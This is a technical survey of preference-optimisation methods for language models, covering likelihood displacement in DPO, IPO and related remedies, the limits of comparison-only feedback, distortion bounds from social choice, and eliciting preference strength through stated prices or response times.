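At the reference policy, the derivatives of the log-probabilities of A and B with respect to $\theta$ are $-1/3$ and $-4/3$. Raising $\theta$ there makes A less probable, so training on the label "A" lowers $\theta$ until the derivative for A is zero, which happens when $2e^{3\theta}=1$, or $\theta\approx-0.231$. Training on the comparison follows the difference between the two derivatives, which is 1 at every $\theta$. The margin is therefore $\theta$, and minimizing the loss, $\log(1+e^{-\theta})$, raises $\theta$ without limit.

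| $\theta$ | Label loss for A | Comparison loss | Probability of B | Probability of A | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.231 | 1.061 | 0.815 | 0.436 | 0.346 | 0.218 |
| 0 | 1.099 | 0.693 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 2.170 | 0.313 | 0.042 | 0.114 | 0.844 |
| 3 | 6.003 | 0.049 | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.997 |

At $\theta=1$ the comparison loss has fallen by more than half, but A, the winner of the comparison, has lost two thirds of its probability, and almost all of the rest is now on C, which no one has judged. This is called *likelihood displacement*, where the chosen response becomes less probable while the comparison loss improves. It happens here because each unit increase in $\theta$ raises A's logit by one relative to B's, and C's by three. Both losses are convex in $\theta$, so the optimiser is not stuck in a poor local minimum. The label loss fails in a different way,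 because its optimum makes B more probable than A. In this small model, no value of $\theta$ both ranks A above B and gives A more than a third of the probability.

The comparison loss depends on A and B only through the ratio of their probabilities, so it does not penalise a rise in C's probability. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a reference policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If annotators prefer A to B, a policy with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 has the same DPO loss as one with 0.12, 0.02 and 0.86, because A is six times as probable as B in both. The paper traces displacement to the cancellation of the normalising constant $Z(x)$. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. A developer can take any optimal policy, multiply the probabilities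 of all the compared responses to a prompt by the same factor, give the remaining probability to any other responses, and still have an optimal policy.

### When one response always wins

The comparison loss in the example has no minimum, because B has never beaten A and the fitted margin therefore grows without limit. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if A always beats B, the optimal policy gives B a probability of zero for every value of $\beta$, the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy.

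This can happen even when people's preferences are not unanimous. If people prefer A 80% of the time, three judgments will all favour A about half the time ($0.8^3\approx 0.51$), and a single judgment is always unanimous. In a small experiment with three possible responses and one judgment of each pair, Azar and colleagues found that DPO converged on the response that won both of its comparisons, however strong the penalty was. The probability of a response that never won went to zero. They argue that RLHF with a separate reward model may be less prone to this, because developers usually regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite.

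The margin can also keep growing when a language model is trained for a long time. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs for 1,000 passes through the data. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247.2 after the first pass to −308.3, while that of the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9, so the gap between them widened from 11.7 to 128.6. The weight $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ shrinks as the margin grows, which slows the growth but never reverses it.

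Azar and colleagues propose *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), which gives the margin a finite target. They start by maximising the policy's average probability of winning instead of a score built from log-odds. A win probability cannot exceed 1, so a unanimous record no longer outweighs the penalty. For a comparison the resulting loss is, up to a constant factor,

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(h_\theta-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2, \qquad
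h_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}
$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. With two responses, an even reference policy and a unanimous preference, the winner ends with probability $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$. That is 0.62 when $\tau$ is 1 and 0.993 when $\tau$ is 0.1, whereas DPO always gives 1. Azar and colleagues prove that the loss is convex in the logits and has a single best policy, provided that the comparisons cover every response the reference policy can give. If the comparisons leave some responses out, infinitely many policies are optimal.

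IPO does not prevent displacement, because its gradient points along the same difference, $g(y_w)-g(y_l)$, and only the weight changes. In the three-response example $h_\theta$ equals $\theta$, so a target of 1 (with $\tau=0.5$) stops training at $\theta=1$, where A has probability 0.114 and C has 0.844. A target of 0.1 would leave A at 0.320 and C at 0.391, reducing displacement by making the policy separate A from B less strongly.

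### Displacement in language models

By 2024, several groups had noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this *likelihood displacement* and asked where the lost probability goes. They call the displacement *benign* if the probability moves to responses as good as the chosen one and *catastrophic* if it moves to much worse ones.

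Their first experiments used a very simple task. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer with one token whether it agreed. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens as labels, then trained it with DPO in ten separate runs, each on a single random prompt. When "Yes" was preferred to "No", Llama-3-8B's probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to a low of 0.03 on average, but the probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". When "No" was preferred to "Never", OLMo-1B's probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. IPO gave similar results.

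The last layer of a language model holds a vector for each token, and a token's logit is the dot product of this vector with the hidden state computed from the preceding text. Training on a comparison moves the hidden state along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which raises the logit of every token whose vector points that way. The three-response example has the same structure, with the single numbers 0, 1 and 3 as the vectors and $\theta$ as the hidden state. The vectors for "No" and "Never" both reflect a negative meaning, which may largely cancel in the subtraction, so the remaining direction can favour "Yes".

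For responses of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a warning score from the hidden states. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and the rejected response, the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$
\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2
$$

This has the same form as the condition on gradients above, with hidden states in place of gradients. The derivation treats hidden states as free parameters, which they aren't in real networks, so the researchers tested whether the result holds there. They ranked the pairs in two public datasets by CHES and trained three models on groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell more in every model when the group had a higher score, and it rose in the groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the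 other did not predict displacement.

One experiment was meant to make two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model marked each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal was preferred to a compliant response. When both responses refused or both complied, a reward model picked the preferred one. The models already refused often, so both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. After DPO on these data, the share of training prompts that Gemma refused fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts.

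Apart from the tie-breaks, the training rewarded only refusal, yet it made the models more compliant. The tie-breaking rule did not cause this, since breaking ties at random gave similar results. Refusals also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two compliant answers. The experiment used small models and a dataset with unusually many near-duplicates, so it shows that catastrophic displacement can happen but not how common it is. Training on a dataset of refusals and non-refusals from many different models caused neither displacement nor a drop in refusals.

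### When the chosen response falls

Similarity between the two responses is one reason training can make the chosen one less likely. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured the gradient product $g(y_w)\cdot g(y_l)$ for a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on test pairs from UltraFeedback and found it positive for 71.4% of them. Lowering the probability of the rejected response therefore usually lowers that of the chosen one too, though the chosen response becomes less likely overall only if this effect outweighs the direct increase from training. Some pairs in the dataset are nearly identical. In one pair, both responses are "Female.", which is harmless because their gradients cancel and the update is zero.

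Another cause arises after the two responses diverge. From there on, each token of the rejected response follows a context that does not occur in the chosen response, so nothing cancels the push to lower its probability. When gradient descent lowers one token's probability, it raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. If the rejected token has probability 0.05 and two alternatives have 0.80 and 0.15, the pushes on the three logits are −0.95, +0.80 and +0.15, so the token that was already most likely gains most. *ECHO* (2026) credits Ren and Sutherland with showing this "squeezing" effect in 2025, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) lists it among the ways in which both responses can decline while their separation improves.

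In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, one gradient step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response, lowered that of the rejected one and barely changed unrelated responses, though a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. After a step on a whole dataset, many chosen responses became less likely, an effect called displacement. They attribute this to correlations between the meanings of responses, which cause the update for one pair to change the probabilities of responses in another. Their theorem about when a response should become more likely has no cross terms between responses, so it cannot by itself predict displacement. Their experiment also doesn't show that training on one pair always avoids displacement, since Razin and colleagues observed it in runs on a single prompt.

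A stronger claim is that the fall is inevitable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that starts from the average log-ratio between the trained and reference policies. For responses drawn from the reference policy,

$$
\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le 0
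$$

Any change to the policy must therefore lower the average log-probability of typical reference responses. This applies to the chosen responses if they are typical of the reference policy, as they roughly are when the developer has first fine-tuned it to imitate them. If the reference policy wrote both responses in each pair, the average log-probability across both must fall, but the chosen responses can still become more likely if the log-probability of the rejected ones falls by more. Chosen responses did become more likely on pairs with low CHES scores, which is further evidence that a decrease isn't inevitable.

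What a comparison does guarantee is a better margin for its own pair. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, prove this for models retrained after someone adds a judgment, and not just for a single gradient step. Suppose training has reached a strict local minimum with a positive definite matrix of second derivatives $H$. Adding a comparison with a small weight $\varepsilon$ and loss $\ell(m)$ moves the minimum, and the margin of the added pair changes by approximately

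$$
\Delta m=-\varepsilon\,\ell'(m)\,(\nabla m)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla m\;\ge 0
$$

because $\ell'(m)$ is negative and $H^{-1}$ is positive definite. The chosen response's own score changes by the same expression with its gradient in place of the first $\nabla m$, and that product can have either sign. Bareilles and colleagues call the guarantee *local pairwise monotonicity* and show that it covers DPO. IPO falls outside their assumptions, since a model whose margin is already 2 will move back towards a target of 1 when someone adds another judgment that the same response won. In their tests on six Llama models, the scores of chosen responses sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and so did those of rejected ones.

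### When the fall is harmless

A response of several hundred tokens can have a probability of $e^{-247}$, so a user would almost never receive that exact text, before or after training. The effect on users depends on the quality of the responses that take its place. A chosen answer may lose probability to a paraphrase, to the same answer with different punctuation, or to something better that was not in the dataset. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction-following in many projects, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting.

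A drop in a response's probability sometimes corrects an error. Kim and colleagues' theorem implies that a response should lose probability if it wins less often than the model predicts. If a response wins 60% of its comparisons but the current margins imply 80%, better-calibrated margins require its probability to fall, even though annotators chose it in most of them.

The size of the fall in the probabilities of chosen responses is also a poor guide to quality early in training. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and a rival method, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with those of the untrained model. After one epoch, DPO had lowered the probabilities of chosen summaries more than the rival method had, but its win rate was slightly higher (51.8%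 against 50.8%, a difference within the noise). DPO's win rate fell to 45.0% after two epochs and 34.7% after four. Of the chosen summaries whose probabilities fell in the first epoch, 99.63% kept becoming less probable in each of the next three. Displacement and poor summaries appeared together after long training, although overfitting could have caused both.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to train on the comparison loss plus a label loss on the chosen response. In the three-response example, training stops at about $\theta=0.09$ when this imitation term has a weight of 1, with A at probability 0.32 and C at 0.39. This prevents most of the displacement but leaves the margin at only 0.09. A weight above 1.5 pushes $\theta$ below zero, so A gains probability but ranks below B. The term often works in large networks, which have more freedom than this example. It prevented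 the drop in refusals in experiments by Razin and colleagues, and *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that a similar term largely suppressed the decline in chosen responses, although it had no comparison run without the term. But in *ECHO*'s experiments, an imitation term on the chosen response did not stop a different failure, in which preference training shifts the hidden states in a common direction until the model's vocabulary collapses.

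Filtering removes the pairs most likely to cause trouble. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and refusal rates rose more than with the imitation term. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more. This filtering discards most of the data, and the results come from a dataset with many near-duplicates.

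Yang and colleagues' DPO-Shift keeps all the pairs but multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1, so the update follows $g(y_w)-f\,g(y_l)$. They prove that, compared with one DPO step, this changes the chosen log-probability by an amount proportional to $(1-f)\,g(y_w)\cdot g(y_l)$, which is positive for most pairs. It also usually reduces the improvement in the margin, so they recommend keeping $f$ close to 1. They report better results than DPO on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench. In the three-response example, $\theta$ still rises without limit when $f=0.9$, but when $f=0.5$ training stops at $\theta=0.42$, where A has probability 0.25. *ACPO* (2026) also treats the two responses differently, in models that process images and text. It kept the chosen response's score steady while the rejected response's score fell, and reached a separation at least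 as large as DPO's.

Pipano and colleagues change the penalty instead. They prove that the DPO loss can also be derived from an objective that penalises departures from the reference policy only on responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset scores at least as well as those in it, the best policy for that objective gives each response in the dataset at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference probability. This limit arises because the KL penalty is defined by the function $t\log t$, where $t=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and this function is lowest at $t=1/e$. Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t=1$. Its loss replaces each log-ratio $\log t$ in the DPO loss with $(\log t)/t$.

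On the summarisation task, SquaredPO's win rate against the untrained model was still 51.0% after four epochs, compared with 34.7% for DPO. Since 50% would mean no change, SquaredPO mostly prevented decline rather than improving the model. Chosen responses still lost probability, though less than under DPO. At the reference policy, where $t=1$, the new log-ratio term has the same derivative as the old one, so the first gradient step is identical to DPO's. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition on the penalty is necessary for resisting displacement, but have not shown that it is sufficient.

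Another approach, *ComPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses similar pairs without following the gradient of a comparison loss. It makes random changes to the model's parameters and checks whether each one raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. It then combines the results into a single direction and moves the parameters that way. In the three-response example, no change to $\theta$ near the reference policy passes this test, because raising $\theta$ lowers the probabilities of both A and B, and lowering it raises both. ComPO would therefore leave the policy unchanged, so it would avoid displacement but learn nothing from the pair.

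The method's convergence proof assumes a hidden objective that improves exactly when a change passes the test. No such objective exists if the model can vary the two log-probabilities freely. For example, one change from a starting point might raise the chosen log-probability by 3 and the rejected one by 1, while another raises them by 1 and 2 respectively. Neither result passes the test against the starting point, and the starting point passes against neither, so all three must be equally good. But the first result passes against the second, so it must also be better. The case for ComPO therefore rests on experiments.

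An extended version, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), supplies them. The researchers first ran DPO on pairs whose log-probabilities under the reference policy differed by more than 3, and then used ComPO, changing only the last layer, on the rest. GPT-4 Turbo compared the results with its own answers on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, with an adjustment for length:

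| Model | DPO on all pairs | DPO on filtered pairs | Filtered DPO, then ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 9.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 24.1% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 4.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 32.6% | 32.9% | 35.8% |

Filtering alone made little difference, possibly because a gap in log-probability is a cruder measure of similarity than CHES. ComPO added one to three percentage points on this benchmark, but on another, Arena-Hard, it lowered Mistral-7B Instruct's win rate from 14.4% with DPO to 10.5%. These figures are point estimates from single runs. In a check on an individual pair, ComPO moved both log-probabilities slightly in the intended directions. In one trial with Llama-3-8B Instruct, the chosen response became about 3% more probable and the rejected one about 10% less probable. Each step tests 1,600 to 1,800 random changes,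 and the runs used 30 GPUs.

Improvements of this size may disappear under a stricter comparison. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 study in which Li tested 20 variants of DPO and found that none outperformed the original after correcting for the number of tests.

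## What is lost when only the winner is recorded

A better optimiser cannot restore information that annotators never gave. A comparison is *ordinal* feedback, which gives only the order of two responses. *Cardinal* feedback also gives the size of the difference, in units that add up, so one improvement of 5 is worth as much as five improvements of 1. A rating from 1 to 5 may not be cardinal, even though it looks it, because a response rated 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as one rated 1.

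*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates the difference with two models and three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous error on a medical prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B is better by 0.2 on each of the other two prompts because its spelling and style are tidier. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but Model A is better by 99.6 in total.

Knowing which response is better would be enough if a developer could pick the response to each prompt separately. How much better it is matters because training changes the responses to all prompts at once, through shared parameters, and improving the response to one prompt can worsen the response to another. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples had a higher loss than at the start. Trade-offs between prompts would produce this pattern,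 though overfitting could account for some of it.

### The impossibility argument

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm can always find the best model from such data. The proof rests on four premises:

1. The developer has a preference over whole models that is complete, transitive, continuous and independent, where independence means that mixing both models with the same third model never reverses the preference. By a standard theorem of decision theory, the developer then values a model at $\sum_{x,y}\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$ for some score $r$.
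2. To prefer one response to another on a given prompt is to prefer a model that gives the first to an otherwise identical model that gives the second.
3. Each record states correctly which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and contains nothing else.
4. Training must choose from a limited set of models. In the proof there are two, which differ on two prompts, and each is better on one of them.

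Two developers can agree on the better response to every prompt and still prefer different models, because different prompts matter most to them. Annotators would produce the same dataset whichever developer's preferences they applied. Any algorithm would therefore return the same model in both cases, and that model would be wrong for at least one developer.

According to a second theorem, two sets of scores, $r^{(1)}$ and $r^{(2)}$, express the same preference over models if and only if $r^{(1)}(x,y)=a\,r^{(2)}(x,y)+b(x)$ for some positive $a$. Comparisons leave the constant $b(x)$ for each prompt undetermined, but it doesn't affect the preference over models. The factor $a$ must be the same for every prompt, and recording only winners can't ensure that. Dividing all scores on the medical prompt by 1,000 changes no winner, but it shrinks Model A's advantage from 100 to 0.1 and makes Model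 B the better model.

Whitfill and Slocum describe the result as a limit on all algorithms that rely solely on ordinal comparisons, but they prove it only for records that never compare an improvement on one prompt with an improvement on another. An annotator could easily say that correcting the medical error matters more than correcting the spelling, and that judgment would still be ordinal. As Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank*, an ordering of differences is enough, under reasonable assumptions, to determine scores up to an added constant and a common scaling factor. Labels can have the same problem as comparisons, since marking single answers "correct" or "incorrect" gives a medical question no more weight than a spelling question.

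### Prompts as voters

The proof shows that an algorithm can choose wrongly, but not how much worse the wrong choice is. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) quantifies the difference. It treats post-training as learning to route prompts among strategies that the model already acquired in pretraining, such as answering directly or checking every step. The model maps each prompt to an internal representation and assigns each representation a strategy or a random mixture of strategies. Because prompts far outnumber representations, many prompts must share one. An ideal annotator provides unlimited, error-free rankings of the strategies' responses to every prompt, at any point during training.

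Zhao and colleagues compare this to an election in which each prompt is a voter and each strategy is a candidate. Prompts with the same representation form an electoral district and must share the same winner. Training determines both the winners and, within the model's capacity, the district boundaries.

One old voting rule, the Borda count, gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. Standard RLHF behaves like this rule. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by how many comparisons they win, a link that *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits to Siththaranjan and colleagues. The values below follow the pattern of an example by Zhao and colleagues, in which the model can't tell three prompts apart and must use one strategy for all of them:

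| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Value on prompt 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total value | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |
| Borda points | 4 | 2 | 3 |

C is not the best strategy on any prompt, but it has the highest total. The Borda count gives C more credit than a count of first places would, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes it as favouring consensus candidates. It still picks A, because it uses only the rankings, which don't show that C is a very close second on two prompts. If C were worth 0.5 on all three prompts, the rankings would be the same and A would be the right choice.

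The theorem covers every algorithm that learns from rankings, including RLHF. For any pretrained model with $S$ strategies, the best attainable model is better than the trained one, under some set of values, by a factor of at least order $\sqrt{S}$. Voting theorists call this factor *distortion*.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose all prompts share one representation, there are 100 strategies, and the prompts fall into ten equal groups, each of which ranks a different strategy first. Whatever mixture the algorithm chooses, at least one of these ten favourites gets a probability of 10% or less. Suppose this is strategy 7, and the prompts in its group value it at 1 and everything else at almost nothing, while all other prompts value every strategy at about 0.01. Using strategy 7 everywhere would give an average of $0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.01=0.109$. The algorithm's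 mixture gives at most $0.1\times 0.1+0.9\times 0.01=0.019$, which is lower by a factor of 5.7. With 10,000 strategies, 100 groups, and a value of about 0.0001 in place of 0.01, the factor is about 51. The rankings would be the same whichever group had the strong preference, so the algorithm could not use them to identify that group.

### How much depends on the routing model

Zhao and colleagues support the routing picture with three findings from other groups. Models improve by imitating reasoning traces even when the traces are noisy or wrong, reinforcement learning on a single example can work well, and reasoning behaviours already appear in models before post-training. This is fair evidence that post-training mostly redistributes existing abilities, but it does not establish that the list of strategies is fixed, and the theorem doesn't cover training that creates new ones. The square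 root depends on routing, but the existence of some loss does not, because the argument with two developers needs only a trade-off between prompts.

Nobody has counted the strategies in a language model, or defined what would make two of them distinct. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) points out that adding a duplicate candidate worsens any bound that depends on the number of candidates, even though it gives voters no new option. It studies voters whose values are linear in a set of features, and its bounds depend on the number of features instead. If thousands of strategies differ in only a few respects that people care about, the loss may be much smaller than $\sqrt{S}$ implies.

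The bound also weakens as the model gets better at telling prompts apart. In its general form, up to a constant, the factor is

$$
\min\left\{\sqrt{S},\ \frac{Q}{\sqrt{Q(\log F+R)}+R}\right\}
$$

for $Q$ prompts, $R$ representations and $F$ ways of sorting prompts into representations that the model could learn. With a million prompts and 100 representations, and ignoring $F$, the second term is 99 and the square root decides. With one representation for each prompt the second term is at most a half, so the theorem implies no loss at all. Language models lie somewhere in between. And since the proof picks the values after seeing what the algorithm does, it rules out a guarantee and does not predict what happens on a typical task.

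Zhao and colleagues believe that reasoning is a realistic case. A model that backtracks to check its work may seldom give the most attractive answer to any one question, yet do best over many questions, like strategy C. For each of 50 maths and reasoning questions, they selected two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro stand in for an annotator. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority. But both answers were always correct, so the experiment leaves out the questions where backtracking helps. It shows only half of the mechanism, that backtracking loses when it is unnecessary. If backtracking rescued 10 answers in 100 and only annoyed the reader in the other 90, it would lose 90 comparisons, and a count of wins can't show whether those losses outweigh the 10 rescued answers.

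### What errors reveal about strength

Both impossibility results so far assume that annotators never err. Under the Bradley-Terry model, errors are useful because they are more frequent when the margin is smaller. A margin of 0.2 wins 55% of judgments and a margin of 100 wins practically all of them, so the frequencies would reveal the difference between the spelling error and the medical error. Earlier proofs that RLHF can find the best policy depend on this information about margins.

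Whitfill and Slocum reply that frequencies measure how obvious a difference is, which isn't the same as how much it matters. Nearly everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with it, and accurate health advice over dangerous advice, so Bradley-Terry gives both improvements about the same large margin. They add that most datasets have only one judgment per pair, though a reward model can pool judgments of similar pairs.

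The form of the noise also matters. Zhao and colleagues consider annotators who choose response $i$ over response $j$ with probability $u_i/(u_i+u_j)$, where $u$ is the response's value. This is also a Bradley-Terry model, with $\log u$ as the score. Responses worth 1 and 0.5 split the judgments 2 to 1, and so do responses worth 0.02 and 0.01. Comparisons do not determine a constant for each prompt, which is harmless when it is added to the values, but here it multiplies them. With this kind of noise, the worst-case factor grows at least in proportion to $S$, faster than in the noiseless theorem, because Zhao and colleagues now allow some prompts to have more value at stake than others.

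### When people disagree

Errors are most informative when they come from one person. If one person judged the same pairs many times independently, the Bradley-Terry fit would recover that person's values up to a constant. Real datasets pool a few judgments from each of many people, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that pooling causes a separate loss. In the paper's model, each user values every response between 0 and 1 and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(y)-u(y')))$, where $\kappa$ sets how reliably choices follow values. The developer wants the highest average value across users. Distortion is now the worst-case ratio of the best possible average to the average that the trained policy achieves.

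Suppose $\kappa$ is 5. About 2.5% of users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining 97.5% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. When A is compared with another response, the first group chooses A 99.3% of the time and the second chooses it slightly less than half the time. Overall, every response wins half of its comparisons against every other, so no number of pooled judgments can single out A, even though its average value is 0.0247 and that of any other response is 0.0098.

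The logistic curve causes this because it flattens out. A preference a hundred times as strong moves the win rate only about forty times as far, so many faint preferences outvote a few intense ones. The ratio between the two averages, in the limit of many responses and very faint preferences, is

$$
\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}
$$

which is 1.08 for $\kappa=1$, 2.5 for $\kappa=5$ and 5.0 for $\kappa=10$. No method can guarantee better if each user gives one comparison. With more comparisons per user, the same limit holds for every method that rarely picks a response that loses to all others, and RLHF is among these.

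RLHF does worse than the limit. Even without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, its distortion can reach about $\kappa$, though it never exceeds the order of $\kappa^2$. With a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy, the distortion can grow exponentially in $\kappa$. The example behind this result has three responses. One appears in almost all comparisons, but the reference policy hardly ever gives it, so the trained policy effectively has to choose between the other two. No scores fit all three win rates, so the fitted scores mostly match the common comparisons and rank a response that only a tiny minority likes above one that a large majority values a little. DPO has the same distortion in this setting.

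An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't use scores. The goal is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other policy within the same KL limit. Those opponents include the policy with the highest average value, which would beat any policy of much lower value. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the best possible guarantee, whichever pairs people compare.

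The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference policy gives, and Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two agree. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper which Haghtalab also co-wrote, is more favourable to RLHF. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse RLHF with rewards clipped to a fixed range and focus on the same mismatch. They call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in the paper's subtitle.

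Disagreement and limited capacity are separate problems. The theorem about routing holds even if all annotators agree. The example with the enthusiasts involves a single prompt, so the developer does not have to trade off one prompt against another.

### Asking for a price

The obvious remedy is to ask people how much better the winner is. Whitfill and Slocum did this with *willingness to pay*, a method from economics. For each pair, a labeller picked the better response and then stated the most they would spend to get it instead of the worse one. Five labellers gave over 25,000 such judgments on pairs from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH dataset. They reported, anecdotally, that each pair took 6 to 10% longer than a plain comparison. A labeller would spend 6.34 to get a proper answer about data structures instead of a spreadsheet error code, and 0.13 to get a slightly more formal explanation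 of the nuclear family.

Whitfill and Slocum use the amounts by replacing the logistic loss with a squared error. Their version of DPO, CDPO, has the loss $(m_\theta-w)^2$, where $w$ is the amount stated for each pair. The IPO loss of Azar and colleagues is similar but has the same target margin for every pair.

On held-out pairs, CDPO's margins matched the labellers' stated amounts with 55.92% lower squared error than DPO's. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that the amounts contain real information. The evidence is weak, because they trained CDPO to minimise this error, while nothing in DPO's training keeps its margins on the labellers' scale.

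A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeller could say which model they preferred overall. In 401 trials, CDPO put more weight on the preferred model 90% of the time and DPO 83%. The two methods disagreed in 48 trials, of which CDPO was right in 92% and DPO in 33% (both were right if the labeller was indifferent). This test matches the theory most closely. However, the researchers had piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising. Labellers who had just priced the three differences may also have simply added up the prices to choose a model.

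In a second experiment, a reward model supplied the labels. CDPO reached a mean reward about 50% higher than DPO's and did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. Since these labels had no human noise, the result shows how useful exact margins would be if developers could get them.

The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the human data:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
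|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO does better on substance and worse on style, as one would expect if it gives more weight to what people value most. But most of the accuracies are close to chance, the table has no error bars, and the size of the advantage depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.01, accuracy weighted by amount was 47.2% for DPO and 75.6% for CDPO; with $\beta$ at 0.25, it was 22.8% and 28.2%. Scores on factual benchmarks such as MMLU hardly differed. The comparison also changes both the data and the loss. A run with the squared error and the same target for every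 pair would have separated their effects.

Graded labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" are a compromise that takes less work to collect. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats them as ordered categories instead of numbers, so no one has to decide how many slight improvements make a large one. Its models predicted the label to within one level about 85% of the time.

### Strength from response times and agreement

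Developers may be able to measure strength without asking for it, from the response times that Xing recommends recording, which tend to be shorter when the difference is larger. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a standard psychological model in which evidence drifts, with random fluctuations, towards one of two boundaries, and the person chooses when it reaches one. If the drift equals the margin $m$ and the boundaries are at $\pm\tfrac12$, and a choice $z$ counts as $+1$ or $-1$, then the average choice and the average time $t$ satisfy

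$$
\mathbb{E}[z]=\tanh\frac{m}{2},\qquad \mathbb{E}[t]=\frac{1}{2m}\tanh\frac{m}{2},\qquad m=\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[t]}
$$

Dividing the average choice by the average response time cancels the curve that flattens at large margins. A margin of 4 wins 98.2% of judgments and a margin of 8 wins 99.97%. Few datasets could be used to detect that difference, but the average response time falls by nearly half. Response times could therefore help most when nearly all judgments favor the same option. The formula needs averages over repeated judgments by people with the same preferences, and it doesn't account for reading time.

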